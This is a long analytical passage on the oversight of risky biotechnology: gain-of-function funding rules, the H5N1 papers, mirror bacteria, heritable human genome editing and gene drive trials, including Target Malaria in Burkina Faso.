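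Jeremy Rifkin, an activist and writer who opposed much of genetic engineering, sued in September with his Foundation on Economic Trends and other plaintiffs. They argued that NIH had approved the test without the environmental study required by the National Environmental Policy Act. On 18 May 1984, a week before spraying was due to start, a judge blocked the test and all other releases that needed NIH approval.

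### What the court demanded

In February 1985 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley test. It objected most strongly to the committee's treatment of dispersal. NIH had warned in its 1976 impact statement that if a dangerous organism spread, stopping the experiments "would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent". Yet the committee's minutes dealt with the subject in one sentence, in which a reviewer said that insects or wind might carry some bacteria to nearby land, but that the numbers would be very small and natural processes would limit their survival. The reviewer had taken the sentence almost word for word from the applicants' proposal.

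That sentence addressed how many bacteria might travel but not what they might do when they arrived. The judges wanted NIH to "evaluate seriously" the risk that bacteria leaving the site would disrupt the ecosystem. NIH had to put the analysis in an environmental assessment and use it to decide, with reasons, whether the test needed a full impact statement. It could not simply state that it had found no significant risk. It also could not just say that the effects were unknown, because federal rules treat high uncertainty as a reason to consider a full statement.

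The university reasonably replied that bacteria lacking the ice protein already existed in nature, and that scientists had produced others with chemicals and seen no harm. The judges answered that, according to the proposal itself, the engineered bacteria would have greater genetic stability and "competitive fitness" than the chemical mutants. At the hearing, the university had also said that the natural bacteria were probably less stable and competitive than the engineered ones. These differences made the engineered bacteria more useful, but they also weakened the comparison the university relied on to argue that the bacteria were safe.

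Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but thought the scientists had probably been right. He pointed out that they had considered many of the environmental issues, though the evidence was scattered through the record. Rifkin's foundation had ignored NIH's invitation to comment, and MacKinnon feared that opponents would use environmental law to stall useful science. His complaint about delay is partly justified, but his account also supports the majority's main point, because nobody outside the committee can check the reasons for a unanimous vote if they are scattered or unwritten.

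The court examined how NIH had reached its conclusion, without deciding whether the bacteria were dangerous. Johnson later suggested that judges do roughly the same with colliders. The court also lifted the order against other releases, but warned that it would block any that NIH approved as carelessly. In practice, the ruling meant that a vote by experts was no longer enough for approval and had to come with an analysis that outsiders could read.

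### The field tests and the end of the committee

A private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, also wanted to test ice-minus bacteria. NIH had little authority over such firms. In June 1985, the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported a ruling that NIH could review industry's release proposals but did not have to. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated the bacteria as a pesticide, which made companies and universities subject to the same review. EPA gave the company a permit and Rifkin's foundation sued again, but in March 1986 a court held that the permit complied with pesticide law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

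By then it had come out that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland building, without permission for an outdoor test. The EPA suspended the permit and fined the company $20,000, a fine it later reduced. The suspension mattered more than the fine because the company lost a growing season.

The company sprayed a strawberry patch in Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987, after vandals had pulled up many of the plants overnight. Lindow's team planted treated potatoes at Tulelake a few days later, almost three years after the date first planned. The bacteria reduced frost damage, and monitoring found little spread beyond the plots. These results were reassuring about these bacteria at these sites, but they could not show how risky other organisms would be. The company never brought the product to market.

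The NIH committee moved on to gene therapy, in which doctors insert genes into patients. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records the agency's proposal to abolish the committee and leave approvals to the FDA, which had legal authority over such trials. NIH (1997) counted 71 written comments on the plan, from patients' groups, companies, scientists and others. NIH then kept the committee for advice and public discussion, but cut it from 25 members to 15 and gave up the agency's power to approve individual trials. In 2019 NIH also ended the committee's review of gene therapy trials and turned it into a panel that advises on new biotechnologies. The guidelines still apply to laboratory work, and local committees do most of the reviewing.

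### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers see Asilomar as a model of responsible restraint. Scientists competing for discoveries stopped when they only suspected danger, and the pause held without a law. They set it to last only until a meeting a few months away. They also asked for research on the risks, and the findings led NIH to relax its rules. The lack of a disaster does not prove that the precautions worked, because K-12 would probably have done no harm anyway. But nobody knew that in 1974, and finding out was worth a short delay to a few types of experiment.

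Critics object that the people who wanted to do the experiments also defined the problem. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. His complaint was a little unfair, since journalists attended the Asilomar conference and NIH later held public hearings. But the 150 people at the conference included only four lawyers and were not a cross-section of the public.

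Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that including the public would have been workable. In 1976 the city council halted the higher-risk work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they supported the scientists' judgement and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

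The narrow agenda did more lasting harm. Berg and colleagues treated the danger as accidental escape. Their only mention of deliberate release was a warning that large-scale use in agriculture might one day cause serious problems. NIH then built its committee around laboratory containment. In 1984 a congressional subcommittee found that the committee's expertise and jurisdiction limited its ability to judge environmental hazards. A year later the appeals court found the same weakness in the committee's minutes. More ecologists at Asilomar might not have prevented the lawsuit, but they would probably have asked sooner what happens to bacteria that spread beyond the field.

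The Asilomar statement does not mention weapons either. Containment offers no protection against a government that wants a dangerous organism. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was then secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. A paragraph on weapons in the statement would hardly have stopped the Soviet government, which was already prepared to break the treaty banning them. The omission did more harm to the meeting's reputation as a general model, because its methods suited careful scientists worried about accidents and offered little protection against anyone else.

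About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers, who included historians as well as biologists, invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists. This time the programme covered biological weapons, organisms designed for use outside the laboratory, and artificial intelligence. Participants discussed who had been left out of the first meeting, and they issued separate appeals on particular problems instead of a single set of rules.

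## Dangerous pathogen research and mirror bacteria

Biologists at Asilomar worried about organisms escaping from laboratories. In 2011 the worry was about two scientific papers, which nobody could take back once they were published.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Two research groups with NIH money had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, sent his to *Nature*.

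The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises federal agencies on research that could be misused. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers with key details removed. Some members feared that someone would use the details to make a weapon. They also feared that more laboratories would take up the work, making an accidental release more likely (Butler and Ledford, 2012, *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*).

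The board met again in late March 2012 to consider revised versions of the two papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. According to NIH's *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012), the board had by then seen clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease in people, and security information, and had heard from flu specialists.

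Some of the alarm had rested on a misunderstanding. Fouchier's virus had killed only ferrets that received extremely high doses directly into the windpipe, not those that caught it through the air, as the journal *Science* explained in a statement quoted in *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Kawaoka told Scientific American, for *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the board had also come to see the public health value of his work, because it showed how few changes separated circulating strains from one that spread between ferrets. The World Health Organization had already advised full publication in February. Removing the details had also proved impractical, because officials had found no quick legal way to share them only with scientists who needed them.

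The board could only advise. The US Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted its recommendation on 20 April, which settled the US government's position. The journals, which had held the papers back voluntarily, then decided to publish them. The firmest legal control came from the Dutch government, which required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June.

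The few months' delay gave the board better information while it could still change its advice. But the scientists had already done the experiments and described them at conferences before the board saw the manuscripts, so the board could control only part of what people would learn.

### A gate that works through funding

The government therefore turned to the experiments themselves. A government can refuse to fund research without passing a new law. The day before the board reversed its advice, officials launched a policy requiring agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to a voluntary 60-day halt, which they extended for a year while governments worked on rules.

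In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most are harmless. The pause applied to work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH found 21 projects or awards that included such work, according to *High-Risk Research*, a 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

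During the pause, NIH commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits of the research. The consultants mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because records of laboratory accidents were too poor to reliably estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic. NSABB concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of the research needed extra review, namely experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly virulent and able to spread uncontrollably among people. It also recommended that the government find a way to oversee such work regardless of who funded it.

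The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a review framework in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. The framework is usually called P3CO, after the White House guidance behind it, *Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight*. An agency considering a grant first judged whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it referred the proposal to a departmental group with expertise in several fields, which assessed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely. The group's recommendation did not bind the agency, which decided whether to fund the work.

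### Why so few projects reached the reviewers

Very few proposals reached the group. GAO examined the files of two awards for making potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible, and according to news reports at the time, the group had reviewed a total of three projects since 2017.

One reason was the narrow definition. A pathogen counted as enhanced only if scientists had increased its ability to spread or cause disease, and the resulting pathogen had to both spread easily and cause serious disease. The framework excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous, and work on surveillance or vaccine production. NSABB had wanted the review to cover few projects, so a low count does not by itself prove that the system failed.

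The other reason, which is harder to defend, is that the departmental group saw only what the funding agencies chose to send, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". GAO found that the wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*) and that HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every project it should. An agency that has picked out a promising proposal also has some reason to hope the proposal falls outside the definition. GAO lists independence from the organisations under review as one of the five elements of effective oversight.

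One argument for letting funding agencies make the first judgement is that their staff read every proposal, understand the science and can ask for a safer design before anyone spends money. A separate body would need similar expertise and might delay a great deal of ordinary microbiology. But outsiders mostly could not check the agencies' judgement, which weakens the argument. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS set a clear standard for referral and publish more information about who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria. By December 2025 HHS had done neither, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

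### From review to prohibition

The Covid-19 pandemic, and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, led to a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a draft from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules as too weak, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

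The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). NIH suspended funding for projects it had identified that June. The deadline passed in September without a replacement, and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that NIH was still paying for some risky virology.

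The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for work on biological agents if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to drugs or vaccines, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such research, interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

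Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get funding after a longer review. The scientist assesses the project and signs a statement on whether the policy covers it. A committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five expert members, helps weigh the risks and benefits and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency checks the statement and sends the assessment to a single review board for the whole government. The board should reply within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases, and the agency then decides whether to fund the project.

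The board will have to weigh harms against benefits, although in theory it only confirms that a project is not the prohibited kind. The definition of that kind depends on serious harm to society, which, according to a footnote, is to be weighed against medical benefits. Two competent boards could therefore classify the same experiment differently. Lipsitch said that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

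The policy addresses part of GAO's complaint. Scientists and their institutions still decide first whether the work meets the trigger, and the funding agency still makes the final decision, but the board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. A scientist or institution that makes a false statement can lose current grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding. Agencies must also word their grants so that an institution that breaks the policy can be sued under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. These penalties are heavy for a university that depends on federal grants, but a scientist who makes a false statement has at most a one in four chance of a random audit that year.

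Microbiologists object that the ban is too wide. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead pay for safer facilities and better training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). GAO's 2026 review found broad agreement that the research carries risks and that it has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but no such agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for experiments whose only promised benefit is to predict what a virus might do, and much weaker for those that test a drug against resistance.

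NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps research that NIH had already flagged paused until the agency has issued its own guidance and the board exists. The guidance was due in mid-November, but in late November Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the policy among future changes and the flagged research as paused. Under the 2017 framework, a proposal went ahead through the normal grant process unless someone referred it. Now research stays paused when officials are late, so the new policy may be stricter than intended.

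### What federal money cannot reach

Like the recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s, these rules apply only to people who want federal grants, and neither NSABB's 2016 advice nor the later policies changed that. Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer on the board, agreed that a policy covering everyone "would be ideal" but said that enforcing it was "beyond our charge", as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). Her answer is fair for an adviser, but it leaves the problem for Congress to solve.

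The 2026 policy uses federal funding to obtain information about privately funded research. An institution that takes any federal life sciences funding must check all its research against the policy's definitions and report privately funded projects of concern each year. A company with no federal money is only strongly encouraged to do the same, and warned that not doing so may affect later applications. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new law, and it leaves the options to a working group. The ban also does not cover purely computational design of a pathogen, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

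Funders can set conditions on research in other countries. NIH could ask questions about Fouchier's research in Rotterdam because it had helped to pay for it. Under the new policy, agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, and elsewhere they must check that a foreign laboratory meets American standards. This keeps American money out of careless laboratories, but the United States also loses influence, because a laboratory that loses its grant can continue with another government's money and without NIH's conditions.

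### Mirror bacteria

Scientists working towards mirror bacteria warned of the dangers before anyone had made one. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Several of them had hoped to build one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up her own project.

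Immune cells recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes cut up the microbes' proteins so that other cells can recognise and attack them. The scientists argued that mirror molecules have the wrong shape for much of this to work. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect mirror ones either. A mirror bacterium could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, so it might grow in soil, in water or inside an animal with few natural checks. The scientists feared lethal infections in many species at once, including people and crops, and did not trust engineered safety features to contain such a bacterium.

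"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. This sets the condition for going ahead in advance and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. The table compares this approach with the US review of funding for dangerous pathogen research.

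| Part | US pathogen funding, 2026 policy | Mirror bacteria, 2024 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proposal that might make a biological agent more dangerous | Any project that aims to create a mirror bacterium |
| Evidence | A risk-benefit assessment and safety plan for that project | Compelling evidence about mirror bacteria in general |
| Decider | The funding agency, after the board's advice | No single body; each funder and laboratory |
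| Default | The project waits | The project does not start |
| Sanction | Loss of grants, exclusion for up to five years, possible legal action | No formal penalty; refusal of funds |
| Exit | Government review at least every four years | New evidence of safety, with nobody appointed to judge it |

The evidence would be hard to get, because the most direct test would be to build the organism. Scientists can still learn a good deal from its parts, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce. Waiting to build a mirror cell also gives up little for now. Mirror molecules have promise as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell.

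The idea has since gained official support. Researchers held conferences on the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. In July 2026 the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding, in a footnote that Wain-Hobson called "excellent". The ban makes the appeal enforceable in the United States, but only for those who take federal money.

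Most of the disagreement concerns the research that leads up to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China whose group makes mirror-image enzymes, considers mirror bacteria a remote prospect and has defended work on the molecules. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a working mirror-image version of the structure that cells use to build proteins. It could produce mirror drugs far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium. A ribosome is not an organism, so the American footnote does not clearly cover it. Stopping before the ribosome is built would sacrifice some useful medicine but leave a wide margin of safety. If research stopped only at the finished cell, laboratories could already have published most of the method, and no later ban could withdraw it.

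## Heritable genome editing and gene drives

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria set their condition at least a decade before they expected anyone to be able to build them. In 2015, geneticists set a similar condition for heritable editing of human embryos, and one researcher violated it within three years.

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place. The usual tool, CRISPR, combines a guide molecule that finds the right sequence with an enzyme, often Cas9, that cuts it. If doctors edit a patient's blood cells, the patient's children won't inherit the change. Heritable editing alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the person who grows from it can pass the change on to children.

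### The rule of 2015

In December 2015 the US, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organising committee's conclusions, published as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), let research on embryos continue as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The committee called it "irresponsible to proceed" to clinical use "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee any use. The committee found that no proposal met these criteria and said the question should be revisited regularly.

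A longer version of the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* lists the committee's reasons, including that edits would be hard to remove from the human population and would not stay in one country. The edits would spread slowly, since a person with one edited copy of a gene passes it to about half of their children. Some carriers might choose to screen their embryos, but a government could guarantee removal only by controlling who had children, which would be far worse than any financial cost.

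The consensus condition caused the most trouble. Nobody had said how many countries or people make a consensus, or who would announce one, whereas scientists can at least describe an experiment that would show editing to be unsafe. Supporters reply that everyone shares the human genome, and that without the condition a few experts would decide for the rest, much as Senator Kennedy had complained after Asilomar. Both points seem partly right. The public has a claim to be heard, but a condition set in advance that nobody can certify amounts to an indefinite ban, and people who want to go ahead will be tempted to interpret it for themselves. A 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligent AI uses a similar condition.

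A committee of the US academies restated the rule in February 2017, in *Human Genome Editing*. The committee would permit clinical trials only to prevent a serious disease, where parents had no reasonable alternative, and only if doctors changed a harmful gene to a version common in healthy people. It also required strict oversight and plans to follow the families for generations, and asked for continuing public input but dropped consensus as a precondition. This made the rule easier to apply, though some critics saw it as a move from "not unless" to "yes, if". The report changed little in the United States, because Congress had already used a clause in the annual budget to bar the FDA from considering such trials.

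### The first edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the edit cured no disease. His own data also suggested that he had not reproduced the natural variant that protects some people from HIV. The project met neither the 2015 rule nor the looser 2017 criteria.

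The news broke just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. Its organisers referred back to the 2015 rule in their *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018). Mainstream scientists condemned the experiment as unethical (Marchione, 2020, *Still too soon to try altering human embryo DNA, panel says*). In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

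The summit's rule carried no penalty of its own and named no reviewer to whom He had to apply. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but no international body existed to receive their concerns. In *Statement by the Co-Sponsoring Presidents of the Summit on Human Gene Editing*, Cicerone, Dzau and colleagues (2015) had said that the academies were ready to set up a continuing forum. Three years later the academies had arranged another meeting, but a meeting was of little use for detecting a secret pregnancy. According to the foreword to the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the births also showed that countries had not agreed on which uses were acceptable or what evidence would show that editing was safe.

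### A path for the first cases

That report came from an international commission with members from ten countries, convened by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society. The Commission worked out what a country would need to do before allowing heritable editing, but did not judge whether any country should allow it. It kept the "unless and until" wording for the scientific part. The requirements applied to any attempt to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

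The Commission would limit early uses to preventing single-gene diseases that severely harm health or cause early death. Doctors could change the harmful version of the gene only to a common, harmless one. Parents would qualify only if they had almost no other way to have a healthy child genetically related to both of them.

Most couples at risk can have a child without the disease and without editing, because a clinic can test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and implant an unaffected one. If both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease, which requires two faulty copies of a gene, about three embryos in four will be unaffected. If both parents have the disease themselves, every embryo will have it, and editing may be their only option. The Commission's criteria also covered couples who could expect at most one unaffected embryo in four, provided they had tried testing at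 least once without success. A couple could face those odds if each parent had one copy of a dominant disease gene, where a single copy is enough to cause illness.

The Commission wanted no child to grow from an embryo that doctors had edited needlessly, but a clinic cannot easily tell at the one-cell stage which embryos carry the disease. Couples with some healthy embryos would have to wait until clinics could tell them apart. Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher quoted in Research Money's *Human genome editing is not safe for clinical use*, said the report showed "in very stark terms" how few parents might benefit. She suggested that governments weigh this before spending scarce research money. Because few couples would qualify at first, delay would also harm few people.

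Researchers would first gather evidence from cultured cells and animals, then study a substantial number of edited human embryos without implanting them. They would have to show that the embryos had the intended edit, no other change at that site, and no more new mutations elsewhere than comparable unedited embryos. They would also have to rule out mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry an edit. Before implanting an edited embryo, the clinic would grow it for several days, remove a few cells and check their DNA. Doctors would then monitor the pregnancy and follow the child into adulthood.

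Even this is incomplete, because a clinic cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. The Commission acknowledged that only human use could fully establish safety, so it set very high laboratory standards. Waiting longer would therefore never remove all the risk to the first child.

### Who would judge the evidence

The Commission separated judging the evidence from deciding whether to proceed. A new International Scientific Advisory Panel would advise on whether the laboratory results met the requirements for a proposed use, and would later review how any children fared. The panel had to exist before any clinical use and assess the science continuously, according to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020). Each country's regulator would decide whether to proceed, but only after a public debate and a national decision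 to permit such uses. Countries without competent regulators should not permit them.

This division makes sense. An international panel has no clinic and no national industry to promote, so it is better placed than an eager regulator to say that the evidence is insufficient. Countries also have religious and moral disagreements about embryos that laboratory results will not settle. But a government could ignore the panel, and couples from stricter countries could travel to that country for the procedure.

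The default was to wait. Each country would set its own sanctions, and a separate channel would receive reports of rogue work, pass them to national authorities and make them public. Before any country went beyond the first class of uses, a second international body would have to define the new class and recommend whether to allow it. This addressed the common fear that doctors who began with fatal diseases would drift towards enhancement.

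A comment published by the International Science Council said that the Commission had not called for a moratorium, but that no scientist could now claim ignorance of the norms. It added that the regulatory proposals were pending a report from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's committee reported in 2021 and favoured a research registry and a way to report concerns. A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable. By the end of 2025 nobody had set up the advisory panel, so the only working checks were national laws.

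In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. That October a San Francisco start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. It promised not to proceed if the research showed that it could not. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at countries where the work might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also set out to develop embryo editing. Preventive's promise resembles the Commission's first condition, but without the panel, the company itself would judge whether it had met that condition, subject only to the law wherever it chose to work.

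### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive spreads an edit through a wild population much faster than an edit in people spreads through families. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, and a drive raises that to nearly all of them, as News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* explains. In a CRISPR drive, the inserted DNA contains the instructions for the cutting tool. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, the tool cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so the mosquito has two copies to pass on.

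A simple model shows the speed. Let *q* be the share of chromosomes without the drive. If mosquitoes mate at random, copying never fails and the drive does no harm, a mosquito passes on an ordinary chromosome only if it inherited two of them. The share in the next generation is therefore *q*². Starting with the drive on 1 per cent of chromosomes, *q* after *n* generations is:

*q*ₙ = 0.99^(2ⁿ)

The drive spreads from 1 per cent of chromosomes to about 27 per cent after five generations and more than 99 per cent after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would on average have stayed at 1 per cent. Real drives meet resistance and uneven populations, so these figures describe an ideal case.

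Target Malaria, a research consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, wants to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. One of its designs disrupts a gene called *doublesex*, so that females that inherit the change from both parents cannot lay eggs. Males continue to spread the change while the population shrinks. News Ghana reports that this drive controlled mosquitoes in large laboratory cages over a year, and that a newer design, which also produces mostly male offspring, eliminated caged populations. A successful release could save many lives, but the insects would cross into countries that had not approved it and might breed with related species.

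### Testing in phases

In 2014 WHO published a step-by-step path for testing genetically modified mosquitoes. *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (US National Academies, 2016) adapted it for gene drives, and WHO later updated its own guidance to cover them. The table gives the US version.

| Phase | Work | What limits escape or spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Set goals, choose possible sites, plan safeguards | There is no organism yet |
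| 1. Laboratory | Test whether the drive works and stays stable over generations | Cages, sealed rooms, traps |
| 2. Confined field research | Study the organism in more natural conditions | Outdoor cages, islands, unsuitable climate |
| 3. Staged release | Make a series of releases in the open | Mainly the design of the drive |
| 4. Surveillance | Watch for mutations, lost effectiveness and ecological harm | Mainly the design of the drive |

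Researchers move to the next phase only after meeting milestones that they, regulators and others set in phase 0. In the committee's hypothetical example, a drive had to reach over 95 per cent of the target species and cut its population by over 60 per cent within a year, and interbreeding with neighbouring species had to stay below 1 per cent over ten generations. If researchers miss a milestone, they go back for more study. Regulators and local communities may also have to agree to each step. The committee wanted an ecological risk assessment before every field test or release, but nobody had done one for a gene drive organism by May 2016, according to the National Academies' *Gene drive modified organisms are not ready to be released into environment* (2016).

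The early phases are sensible, but phase 3 offers less protection than its name implies. Starting small helps when the early steps can be withdrawn, as a developer can do with an AI model under hosted access. In the simple model, releasing a tenth as many insects delays the drive's spread by only three or four generations. A very small release might die out by chance, but nobody should rely on that. The last dependable chance to stop a self-sustaining drive is before the first open release, and an island trial may already be that release if insects can leave the island.

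### Designs that limit spread

Biologists have therefore tried to build the limits into the organism. In a split drive, researchers supply the cutting enzyme and its guide separately, so neither part can spread the edit alone. The US committee thought split drives well suited to laboratory work and saw only a remote chance that the parts would recombine into a full drive. A self-limiting drive might carry a toxin and its antidote, and disappear over time or when exposed to a chemical. Laboratories can also design a drive to target a DNA sequence that wild members of the species lack.

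Other designs are meant to repair the damage afterwards. A reversal drive spreads through the altered population and restores the original sequence, in a form that the first drive cannot cut. Researchers had shown this in the laboratory by 2016, but never outdoors. The cutting enzyme and guide would remain in the population, and the second drive would need its own safety assessment. A reversal drive could not restore a species that had already disappeared, though people might reintroduce it from captive stock. The committee therefore advised against relying on a reversal drive alone.

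Limiting a drive's spread in advance looks more dependable than releasing a second drive to counteract the first. But a drive that fades has to be released repeatedly, which weakens the main attraction of gene drives for poor countries, that a few releases might protect a large area. Even so, a fading drive would let researchers learn from open releases while they could still stop.

### The 2018 decision on gene drives

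In November 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, agreed on conditions for releasing gene drive organisms. Their decision, *Synthetic biology*, calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case and with measures in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

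Campaigners did not get the moratorium they wanted but still called the decision a landmark, according to IP-Watch (2018). The decision is legally weak because it leaves the final choice to each government, lets each interpret "where appropriate" for itself, and sets no penalty for ignoring the conditions. The default is still to wait, however, and governments can revise the terms at later conferences. At their October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, they adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

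### Burkina Faso stops a trial

Target Malaria had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 and released sterile modified male mosquitoes there in 2019. The males of its next strain had no gene drive and fathered mostly sons, which do not bite. Target Malaria (2025) says that the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release in July 2025, that an ethics committee agreed, and that the villages at its field sites consented. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan.

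A week later police raided the partner institute and sealed its laboratories. Scientists said they had been "treated like criminals", according to minutes quoted in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). On 22 August the government ended the project. The scientists killed the mosquitoes in their insectary, and officials sprayed the village with insecticide.

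The government gave no reasons at first (Patinvoh, *Burkina*, 2025). It later cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, according to *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (UA.News, 2026). *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APAnews, 2025) reported that a local coalition had campaigned against the release. *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (AFP, 2025) instead reported the order in the context of the military rulers' pressure on non-governmental organisations. A government has the right to change its policy, but when it ends a project weeks after approving it and publishes no new evidence, future applicants learn little about what would satisfy the reviewers.

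The episode also shows why it helps to start without a gene drive. The government could reverse its decision because the released males would soon die and their modification would become rarer over the generations. Spraying one village would have done little against a self-sustaining drive that had already spread beyond it.

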